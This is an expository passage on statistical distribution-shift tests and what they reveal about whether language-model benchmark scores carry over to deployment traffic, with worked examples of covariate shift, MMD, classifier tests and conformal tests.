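# Can a distribution-shift test tell whether a model's benchmark results hold on deployment traffic?

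## What a benchmark score says about other inputs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. For a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, the tasks may be mathematics problems, programming exercises or requests that a safe model should refuse. The evaluator runs the model on every task, grades each answer and reports the average. In deployment, people send the model other inputs, and the average may not hold for those. A distribution describes which inputs can occur and how often. Statisticians use distribution-shift tests to look for a difference, or shift, between the distribution in the evaluation and the one in deployment.

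Some notation makes the problem exact. Let X be the input: everything the model receives before it answers, including the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the results of any tools. A request to repair a Python function, with the file attached, is one input. Let Y be the graded outcome, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If benchmark inputs follow a distribution P, and a_P(x) is the probability that the model's answer to input x passes, then the benchmark score estimates

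S_P = Σ P(x) · a_P(x), summed over all inputs x.

The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) also defines task performance as an average over an input distribution. The evaluator estimates this average from an independent random sample of questions. Deployment performance is S_Q = Σ Q(x) · a_Q(x), where Q(x) is the share of deployment inputs that are x and a_Q(x) is the model's pass rate on x in deployment.

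A benchmark score can refer to two kinds of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, and the report notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither is the same as accuracy on deployment traffic, where the questions may not resemble the benchmark's at all.

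### Changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes

An input shift is a difference between P and Q. One occurs when a homework assistant receives more essay requests in exam season, or when someone rewords a benchmark's questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) concludes from results on reworded questions that benchmarks may compare models reasonably well but overestimate their absolute performance.

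Conditional invariance means that Y, given X, has the same distribution in the evaluation and in deployment. For example, the model is as likely to solve a particular algebra problem for a user as it was in the evaluation. If the inputs shift but conditional invariance holds, statisticians call the change covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a new distribution for X with the old distribution for Y given X. The homework assistant fits this definition if the model handles each kind of essay as well as before. If conditional invariance fails, the change is called concept shift, as when the same answer to "Who is the prime minister?" is correct one month and wrong the next.

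If X contains everything the model receives, and nobody changes the model, its settings or the grading rule, only a change in the facts can cause concept shift by altering the verdict on a given input. But developers do update models, and users may judge an answer more strictly than the benchmark's graders did. Testers also rarely work with the whole of X. For text, they usually compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that "I forgot my password" and "I can't log in" receive similar lists. Whatever the embedding leaves out can differ between evaluation and deployment, so pass rates can change at the same value of the embedding. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) allows for such summaries of the input. Whether a change counts as input shift or concept shift therefore depends partly on how much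 of the input the tester records.

### Four deployments

Benchmark data and deployment traffic can differ in three separate ways: in their inputs, in the outcomes for a given input, and in the average score. People who rely on a benchmark score care mainly about the average, but most tests check one of the other two.

If a benchmark is half coding and half writing, a model that gets 90% of the coding and 70% of the writing right scores 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the input in this example is only the kind of request, coding or writing.

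| Deployment | Coding / writing share | Correct on coding / writing | Score | Inputs alike? | Outcomes given input alike? | Score alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 50% | 90% / 70% | 80% | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 20% / 80% | 90% / 70% | 74% | no | yes | no |
| C | 50% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 70% | yes | no | no |
| D | 80% / 20% | 82.5% / 70% | 80% | no | no | yes |

A test of the inputs that never errs raises an alarm in B and D. It catches the six-point loss in B, misses the ten-point loss in C, and gives a needless alarm in D, where a larger share of coding exactly offsets worse coding. An error-free test of conditional invariance also gives a needless alarm in D, and it catches the loss in C but misses the one in B. If neither test raises an alarm, the score must be the same, because both ingredients of the sum are the same. If either does, the score may or may not have changed.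 With a stated tolerance of, say, five points, B and C are harmful shifts and D is not.

No improvement to the input test would help with C, because its inputs have exactly the same distribution as A's. The two deployments differ only in their labels, the trusted graded outcomes for deployment outputs, which unlabelled traffic lacks.

With labels, one can split a change in the score into its sources. The split in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first changes the mix of inputs while holding the pass rates at their old values, then changes the pass rates under the new mix:

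S_Q − S_P = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · a_P(x) + Σ Q(x) · [a_Q(x) − a_P(x)].

In B this gives −6 and 0 points, in C 0 and −10, and in D +6 and −6. Cai and colleagues object that pass rates can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places. They therefore compare them on a shared mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both places. The change then has three parts: the move from the evaluation mix to the shared mix, the change in pass rates on the shared mix, and the move from the shared mix to the deployment mix. Their preferred shared mix would split D into +3.66, −5.12 and +1.46. Both splits of D add up to zero, but how much of a change is attributed to the inputs depends partly on the convention used.

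The split is still useful because the remedies differ. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether people have a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the kinds of people the model already predicted poorly, refitting it on reweighted West Virginia data may help. If people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, the developer may need new data from Maryland or extra variables.

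Reweighting also works on a benchmark score. The weight is the density ratio, which is how much more common an input is in deployment than in evaluation. In B it is 1.6 for writing and 0.4 for coding, and the reweighted benchmark score is 74%, the correct figure. The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in deployment must also occur in the evaluation, because reweighting can't supply results for untested tasks. It also requires conditional invariance. In C the weights are all 1 and the reweighted score stays at 80%, ten points too high. In D the reweighted score is 86%, six points too high, although the unweighted score was right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark builders publish deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives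 estimators for such scores. The second paper states the covariate-shift assumption openly, as it should, because the weighted score looks as precise in C and D, where it is wrong, as in B, where it is right.

### What an alarm means

In practice, tests use samples, so they are sometimes wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled deployment requests are writing requests. The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that writing still makes up half of the traffic. If that is true, 5.7% of such samples would have a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40. This percentage is the p-value. A tester who reports a shift only when the p-value is below 0.05 would not report one here.

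The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. The 0.05 threshold keeps it to 5% at most (in this example it is 3.5%, because requests come in whole numbers). Power is the probability of an alarm when a difference exists. If writing made up 60% of traffic, a test on 100 requests would raise an alarm only 46% of the time. If it made up 80%, as in deployment B, the test would almost always raise one. The lack of an alarm may therefore mean that nothing changed or that the sample was small. A low p-value does not measure the size of a shift, and a very large sample will produce one even when the difference is too small to matter.

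*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) tests the null hypothesis that the distribution of outcomes given the input is the same in both samples, while allowing the distribution of inputs to differ. Rejecting the null hypothesis is therefore evidence *against* covariate shift, although the title could be read the other way. The test needs labels from both samples.

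### Benchmarks as samples

All of this assumes that a benchmark's inputs come from a well-defined distribution P. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, holds that a safety evaluation supports inferences about deployment only if its test inputs represent the deployment inputs, a condition Kaur calls distributional validity. Few benchmark builders have tried to meet it by random sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Random sampling was the only method for 7.0% of them and played some part in 17.1%. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, using whatever data was at hand, and a further 27.0% relied on it partly. Even the random samples came from collections the builders had defined, such as informal passages in scientific papers, and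 not necessarily from real traffic. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore gives little idea of how it would do on the same kinds of problem with awkward numbers.

In an earlier study, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much the choice of prompts matters. They point out that a plain average treats the prompts as a representative sample of some use, while the use that matters varies from one user to the next. They collected results on four benchmarks, with roughly 1,000 to 1,200 prompts each, from 8 to 14 models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation.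 ANLI and HellaSwag test inferences about short texts, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and CNN/Daily Mail tests news summarization.

They first tested whether models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. They shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which preserves the model's average but destroys any pattern that models share, and counted how often a shuffled table showed more similarity between prompts than the real one. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading, 16 of the 27 versions of this test gave a p-value below 0.05. That count understates the result, because three of the other 11 versions had no power. They used the average rate at which two prompts receive the same verdict, which shuffling cannot change. Prompts do seem to come in groups that models tend to pass or fail together. If so, a score depends on how many prompts from each group the benchmark's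 builders included.

Siska and colleagues then reweighted the prompts according to clusters in the models' results, which moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. They also drew 100,000 sets of weights at random. Accuracy changed by up to 10% on the three right-or-wrong benchmarks, scores on CNN/Daily Mail changed by up to 3%, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws.

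The random weights are weaker evidence about deployment than they seem. Drawing weights this way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating sampling error. With 1,200 right-or-wrong outcomes and an accuracy near 60%, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, so the extremes of 100,000 draws should lie about six points above and below the average. Sampling error in a test of that size would therefore produce most of the reported movement even if use didn't change, and the two ANLI leaders were close to a tie. A real change of use shifts the weights of whole blocks of prompts together, as in deployment B, and its effect can be larger or smaller than that of random weights.

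They also found that prompts with similar embeddings tended to produce similar results across models only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, prompt embeddings showed no such relationship, but embeddings of human-written explanations of why a model had failed did. This matters for tests that use embeddings, because two questions can have similar embeddings but differ in what determines whether a model gets them right. Embeddings have still been useful elsewhere. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by embedding to correct for dependence between them, and report errors 4% to 73% smaller on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts.

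A benchmark's mix can also be described by the difficulty of its items. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks, based on which models solved it, and placed the items on a scale from 0 to 1. They then computed how far, on average, the items would have to move along the scale to be spread evenly. This distance was at least 0.1 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks, and ScienceQA had the largest, at 0.178. They also proved that if the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then the gap on the benchmark and the gap under a target mix differ by at most L times the distance between the two mixes. The mathematics benchmark MATH-500 is 0.164 from an even spread, so if L is 50 points, a model that leads by more than 8.2 points on MATH-500 would still lead under an even spread.

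Sun and colleagues offer the even spread as a neutral default for evaluators who know nothing about the intended use. It does not estimate the difficulty mix of any real deployment. An evaluator who knows the intended use can put its difficulty mix in the formula instead. The bound still assumes that each model performs the same at a given difficulty on the benchmark and in deployment. This is conditional invariance again, with difficulty as the only recorded feature of the input.

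## Tests that compare the inputs alone

Deployment traffic usually arrives without labels, but a tester can still compare its inputs with the benchmark's. A two-sample test uses a sample from each to test the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution, P = Q. Three common tests differ in how they set the alarm threshold and in their statistic, a number that tends to grow as the samples become less alike. All three work on numbers, so we assume for now that the tester has already turned each text into an embedding.

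### The classifier test

If evaluation and deployment inputs have the same distribution, nothing about an input gives away which sample it came from, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test with five steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of evaluation and deployment inputs, and mark each with its origin.
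2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the origin of an input.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part. This accuracy is the statistic.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

Under the null hypothesis, each held-out prediction is correct with probability 1/2, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. Guessing on 1,000 held-out inputs gives 527 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time, so 527 is the threshold for a tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. The samples need to be equally large, because if nine-tenths of the pool came from deployment, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy by always answering "deployment".

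The classifier's accuracy is easy to interpret. In deployment B, where writing rises from half of the requests to 80%, the best possible rule assigns every writing request to deployment and every coding request to the evaluation, and it is right 65% of the time. The tester can also read the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigned to deployment to see what is new about them.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on text, using 5,903 papers from a machine-learning conference. With held-out sets of 138 to 394 papers and a 1% false-alarm rate, a small neural network separated topics such as neuroscience and deep learning in all 500 trials for each pair. When both samples contained papers on Bayesian inference, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. These differences were easy to detect because they were between whole papers on different subjects. The test is less effective with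 little data because the inputs used for training cannot be used to compute the statistic, a weakness that *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also notes.

A classifier can tell two samples apart by differences that don't matter to the tester. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also compared real photographs with pictures from generative adversarial networks. Every test separated the two almost perfectly on raw pixels, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left a checkerboard-like pattern. The comparisons became useful only after the researchers converted the images into features from a network trained on natural photographs. Benchmark prompts can also contain patterns unrelated to the task. If every benchmark question ends with "Answer with a single letter" and no user writes that, a classifier will separate the samples perfectly, and the tester will learn little about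 whether the tasks differ.

The result also depends on how good the classifier is. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) asked a language model to separate 100 user queries from 100 machine-written imitations. It was right 54% of the time without guidance, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.14), and 65% of the time when given a list of typical signs of machine-written text, such as overly polished grammar (p = 0.000013). Only the first result supports the abstract's description of the imitations as indistinguishable from human queries.

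### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare the samples without training a classifier. Their statistic, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needs a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. For m evaluation inputs x and n deployment inputs z,

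MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ).

The first two sums leave out each input's pairing with itself. In words, the statistic is the average similarity within the evaluation sample, plus the average similarity within the deployment sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples.

The simplest kernel for the coding-and-writing example equals 1 when two requests are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two evaluation requests match 50% of the time, two deployment B requests match 68% of the time, and an evaluation request and a deployment B request match 50% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18, and it would be 0 if the two mixes were the same.

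The figure 0.18 means little by itself, because MMD values from different kernels are not comparable. Testers usually set the threshold by permutation instead:

1. Compute MMD² for the real samples.
2. Pool all the inputs and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for these groups, and repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

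If 19 of the 999 shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 0.02. The procedure works because an input's origin is arbitrary under the null hypothesis. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) states formally that permuting the pooled sample leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The real value is therefore another draw from the same distribution as the shuffled ones, whatever the sample size.

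This argument assumes that the inputs are independent draws, which is often untrue of traffic. If a few users send hundreds of similar messages each, those messages are all in the deployment sample, while the shuffles spread them over both groups. The real MMD² can then exceed nearly all the shuffled values even if the distribution hasn't changed. Sampling one message per user is a simple way to avoid this.

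Permutation is also slow, because each shuffle takes time proportional to the square of the sample size. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022) proposes a variant that needs no shuffles and has only slightly less power. The same shuffling argument applies to other statistics. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how many reference inputs have another reference input as their nearest neighbour, and gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of that count under shuffling.

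The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. With the exponential kernel above, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical, so a large enough sample will reveal any difference. Gretton and colleagues point out that a second-degree polynomial kernel cannot separate two distributions with the same mean and variance, however large the sample.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

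The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the samples on a single number per input, such as the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. For every possible value z, the tester finds the share of evaluation inputs with a confidence of at most z, F_P(z), and the same share for deployment, F_Q(z). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|, over all values of z.

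Suppose 40% of evaluation answers and 55% of deployment answers have a confidence of 0.8 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other confidence level. Then D is 0.15. For a continuous quantity, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis depends only on the sample sizes, so the tester can look up the threshold. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 0.19 for two samples of 100 and about 0.06 for two samples of 1,000. A D of 0.15 would be significant with the larger samples but not the smaller ones.

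To monitor several numbers, such as the coordinates of an embedding, a tester can run one test on each, but more tests mean more chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 32 numbers and a permitted rate of 5%, the tester raises an alarm only if some p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated over time. A team that runs one test a week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year even if the traffic never changes.

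Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how the features occur together. Suppose that in both samples half of the requests are long and half concern code, but the long requests are mostly code in the evaluation and mostly prose in deployment. Each feature has the same distribution in both samples, so separate tests find no difference. MMD or a classifier that uses both features can detect the change.

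### What a reduction hides

None of these tests work well on raw text. Prompts vary in length, two samples rarely contain the same prompt twice, and one prompt can't be subtracted from another to give a distance. Alibi Detect's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews*, a guide to an open-source monitoring library, notes that testers can apply two-sample tests directly to tables or images but must first reduce each text to a list of numbers.

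If two samples come from different distributions after a reduction, the original inputs do too. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) makes this point about text embeddings in a study of tweets. But a reduction can hide a difference, because different texts can have the same embedding.

Word counts are the crudest reduction. A classifier using them can detect only differences in word frequency, as *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes, so it couldn't distinguish a set of prompts from a copy with the words scrambled. Embeddings preserve more of the meaning, but how well they detect shifts depends on the embedding model. *The Advantage of Language Model-Based Embeddings*, published by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, reports that on three text collections, embeddings from large language models were generally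 more sensitive to shifts than older kinds, and that one older method, Word2Vec, generally performed poorly.

A more sensitive test isn't always more useful. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes shifts in background features, such as formality, from shifts in meaning, and finds that text classifiers tend to keep working when the background shifts. An embedding-based test may flag a background shift but miss a change that matters more. For example, giving a math problem the kind of awkward numbers that AIME avoids may barely change its embedding.

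A test can also compare model outputs, such as the model's confidence or perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A test on confidence cannot detect a change that does not affect confidence, such as a new topic on which the model is just as confident but more often wrong.

Privacy rules prevent Levit and colleagues from reading the traffic of the office software they monitor, so they reduce each interaction to 21 descriptors. A language model inside the protected system assigns 17 of them, such as intent and tone, and the system measures the other four, such as query length, directly. The team computes how closely a test set matches the traffic on these descriptors. A score of 1 means that each category has the same share of the test set as of the traffic. A score of 0 means that the test set matches the traffic no better than it would if its shares were randomly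 reshuffled among the categories. The reshuffles calibrate the scale but do not give a p-value.

The existing hand-made test set for Excel tasks scored 0.284. A machine-written set designed to match the traffic scored 0.917, and on it a language-model judge rated the product's accuracy at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.29 on the old set. This suggests that the old set overstated the product's accuracy. But the team had matched the new set on the same descriptors that the score uses, so the 0.917 doesn't show whether the set matches the traffic on other features, such as difficulty. In a separate analysis of 5,293 interactions that users had rated, only seven descriptors had a stable relationship with the ratings. A test could therefore flag a shift in one of the others that has little to do with whether users are satisfied.

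### Which combination detects the most

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the controlled comparison that later studies and software have followed. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They simulated ten kinds of shift by adding noise of three strengths; rotating, moving and enlarging images by three different amounts; making small changes designed to fool a classifier; removing images of one class; and combining some of these. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They then compared 10 to 10,000 of the shifted images with unaltered ones at the 5% significance level, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

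The reductions ranged from leaving the image unchanged to compressing it to 32 numbers in several ways. One of these ways was an untrained autoencoder, a compressing network with random weights. Another reduction used an image classifier's probabilities for the ten classes. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of the combinations detected. The researchers stopped the MMD tests at 1,000 images because they took too much computation.

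| Reduction and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the class probabilities did best overall, and a deployed classifier already computes those probabilities. The classifier test did badly with 100 images or fewer and improved with more.

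These averages combine very different results for different kinds of shift. With the best combination, 20 images were enough to detect every case in which the sample contained only zeros (or the equivalent CIFAR-10 class), some of them altered. The weakest noise went undetected in 90% of runs even with 10,000 images. Removing some or all of one class, which changes only the mix, was detected in 7% of runs with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Of the simulated shifts, this is the closest to a change in what users ask for, and it was among the hardest to detect. However, it removes at most about a tenth of the images, so the mix changes less than in deployment B.

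Later work qualifies both the choice of reduction and the choice of test. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, trained a classifier that recognized the shape of an object in simple drawings with 100% accuracy. When they changed the size or position of the objects, tests on the classifier's predicted shapes never detected the change, and tests on its probabilities detected it only sometimes, with large samples. A classifier tends to keep only the information it needs for its own task. Tests that used general-purpose compression instead failed to detect changes in the mix of shapes. A test that ignores some features may even be preferable for monitoring a model's accuracy, as long as those features don't affect whether the model's answers are right.

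*Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings* (Feldhans and colleagues, 2021) found that MMD outperformed separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on text, whereas Rabanser and colleagues had found the two approaches comparable. The Bonferroni correction may partly explain the difference, because it is much more severe for the hundreds of coordinates in a typical embedding than for ten class probabilities. Feldhans and colleagues also found that the tests worked better on smaller embeddings, which is consistent with the tests' general loss of power in high dimensions.

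Rabanser and colleagues left language for future work. Their best-performing method can't be applied directly to a language model that writes free text, because such a model has no short, fixed list of class probabilities. The tester has to choose a substitute, such as average confidence per word, and the image results don't show how well that would work.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

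Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When they took the evaluation images from one half of the circle around each object and the "deployment" images from the other half, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even found a shift, also harmless, between MNIST's own training and test sets, which many researchers treat as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

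Rabanser and colleagues suggest a heuristic, based on the classifier test, for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. If the test detects a shift, the tester obtains labels for the deployment inputs that the classifier most confidently assigned to deployment and measures the model's accuracy on them. Low accuracy suggests a harmful shift. In their experiments, the heuristic worked with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample.

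The most unusual inputs are not a random sample of the traffic, however, so accuracy on them does not estimate the deployment score. In deployment B, they would be writing requests, which the model gets right 70% of the time. The heuristic would correctly detect harm but overestimate the loss as ten points instead of six. In D, they would be coding requests, which the model gets right 82.5% of the time, and the heuristic would correctly find no harm. In C, the inputs haven't changed, so the alarm that starts the procedure would go off only by chance. The heuristic can also exaggerate a rare problem. If 1% of the traffic is in a language the model can't handle, accuracy on the most unusual inputs may be close to zero, although the overall score falls by at most one point.

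### What each result justifies

If the samples are random and independent, rejecting the null hypothesis justifies concluding that the recorded features of the inputs differ, but not that the score has fallen. Deployments B and D have the same best-classifier accuracy (65%) and the same MMD² (0.18), but only B's score is lower. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a study of programs that analyse how the parts of a text relate, traces the problem to the design of the tests. Most two-sample statistics measure changes in features without using any information about the model being evaluated.

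A rejection is also unsurprising when the benchmark wasn't sampled from real traffic. Exam questions and chat messages, for example, differ in so many ways that a reasonable test with enough data will almost certainly find a difference. The tests are more informative when the reference sample comes from traffic. If a team graded a random sample of January's requests, comparing those requests with June's can show whether the sample still represents what users send. A rejection is then a reason to reweight the January results or grade new requests.

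If the test does not reject, this means only that these samples, reduced in this way, gave too little evidence of a difference. Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test is guaranteed to detect a difference at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. For example, a new kind of dangerous request that makes up one in 10,000 inputs would be absent from about 90% of samples of 1,000. Even if the tester knew that P = Q, a loss like the one in deployment C would still be possible.

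## Conformal tests of whether outcomes given the input have changed

A tester needs labels to detect a loss like the one in deployment C. With a random sample of deployment inputs and a trusted grade for each of the model's answers, the tester can estimate the deployment score by averaging the grades. But the average doesn't show why that score differs from the benchmark's, or whether the tester can keep reweighting the benchmark results as the traffic changes. Both depend on conditional invariance, which conformal tests check.

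Hu and Lei describe their test as the first use of conformal prediction to test a hypothesis. When answers are graded right or wrong, their null hypothesis is that a_P(x) = a_Q(x) for every input x, whatever the mix of inputs. The title of the 2023 journal version, *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum*, describes the null hypothesis more directly.

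### Ranks as p-values

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, is mainly a way to attach error margins to predictions. It relies on a simple fact about ranks. Take nine evaluation examples and one deployment example, each consisting of an input and its graded outcome, and give each a score by some fixed formula. If all ten are independent draws from the same distribution, the deployment example is equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Let R be its rank, m the number of evaluation examples and ζ a random number between 0 and 1. Then the conformal p-value

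U = (R − 1 + ζ) / (m + 1)

is uniform between 0 and 1. If the deployment example has the third-lowest score of the ten, for instance, U falls somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3. This holds for any distribution and any scoring formula, as long as the tester chose the formula without using these ten examples.

The formula does determine which changes the p-value can reveal. Hu and Lei use

V(x, y) = f₁(y | x) / f₂(y | x),

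which is the probability of outcome y on input x in the evaluation, divided by its probability in deployment. If conditional invariance holds, V is 1 for every example. In deployment C, the model gets 70% of writing requests right in the evaluation and 50% in deployment, so a correct writing answer has V = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and an incorrect one has V = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Coding answers have V = 1. Incorrect writing answers are more common in deployment, so deployment examples tend to rank low, and their p-values average less than 1/2. With many evaluation examples, the average in C is 0.425. More familiar scores, such as the size of a prediction error, do not guarantee a lower average for every kind of change.

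### Weights for different inputs

If the inputs differ, the ranks stop being uniform even when conditional invariance holds. Deployment B has more writing requests than the evaluation, and the model fails on those more often. B's examples would rank low under any formula that gives failures a low score, even though the model does as well on each kind of task as it did in the evaluation.

Tibshirani and colleagues had already solved this problem for prediction, with a method called weighted conformal prediction. Let g(x) be the density ratio. Suppose someone sees all m + 1 examples but not which of them came from deployment. If conditional invariance holds, an example with g = 4 is four times as likely to be the deployment example as one with g = 1. Each example should therefore count in proportion to its g, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted p-value is

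U = (total weight of examples with a lower V) + ζ × (total weight of examples with the same V),

where the deployment example itself is always among those with the same V. With the correct g, U is again uniform under the null hypothesis.

Here is one p-value worked out in full:

| Example | g | V | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Evaluation 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Evaluation 3 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
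| Evaluation 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Deployment | 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The values of g add up to 10, so each weight is g/10. Only the fourth evaluation example scores below 0.7, and no other example ties with the deployment example, so U = 0.2 + 0.4ζ, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and averages 0.4. Without weights, each example would count for one-fifth and U would be 0.2 + 0.2ζ, which averages 0.3 and makes the low score look more surprising than it is.

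Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from airfoils (wing sections), a dataset that later papers have reused. They computed intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. Over 5,000 trials, the intervals without weights contained 90.2% of outcomes on average when the inputs had not shifted and 82.2% when they had. Weights based on the true density ratio raised the average under shift to 90.8%.

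The weighted intervals varied more from trial to trial because a few heavily weighted examples influence them more than the rest. A common rule of thumb for this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σg)² / Σg². In deployment B, half of the benchmark answers have a weight of 1.6 and half have 0.4, so 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 735 unweighted ones.

### The full procedure

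One p-value is weak evidence, so Hu and Lei combine K of them:

1. Split the labelled evaluation examples and the labelled deployment examples at random, each into a fitting part and a testing part.
2. On the fitting parts, train a classifier to predict from the input alone whether an example came from the evaluation or from deployment. With equally large samples, an input that has an 80% chance of coming from deployment has g = 0.8/0.2 = 4.
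3. Train another classifier to predict the origin from the input and the outcome together. Its odds of evaluation against deployment, multiplied by g, estimate V.
4. Give each of the K deployment examples in the testing part its own batch of m evaluation examples, and compute its U.
5. Compute T = √(12K) × (1/2 − mean U). At the 5% level, reject the null hypothesis if T is at least 1.645.

The separate batches keep the p-values independent. A uniform number between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so under the null hypothesis T has approximately a standard normal distribution. With K = 100, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the mean U is 0.42 (T = 2.77) but not if it is 0.47 (T = 1.04). In deployment C, T would average 2.6 with K = 100 if the tester had the exact g and V and large batches.

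Most of the deployment labels go into fitting the classifiers. Hu and Lei recommend using about n/ln(n) of the n labelled deployment examples for the p-values, so with 1,000 examples, 145 are used for the p-values and 855 for fitting. They found batches of m = 10 adequate and batches of 50 more powerful. In their simulations, they used 1,000 labelled deployment examples with 2,305 labelled evaluation examples for m = 10 and 8,105 for m = 50.

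The classifier in step 2 needs only inputs, so it can use unlabelled traffic. A team with millions of logged requests and a few hundred grades can estimate g from the requests and keep the grades for the other steps.

Because the split and ζ are random, two testers can get different p-values from the same data. A tester can reduce this variation by repeating the procedure with many splits and using twice the median p-value.

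### When the false-alarm rate holds

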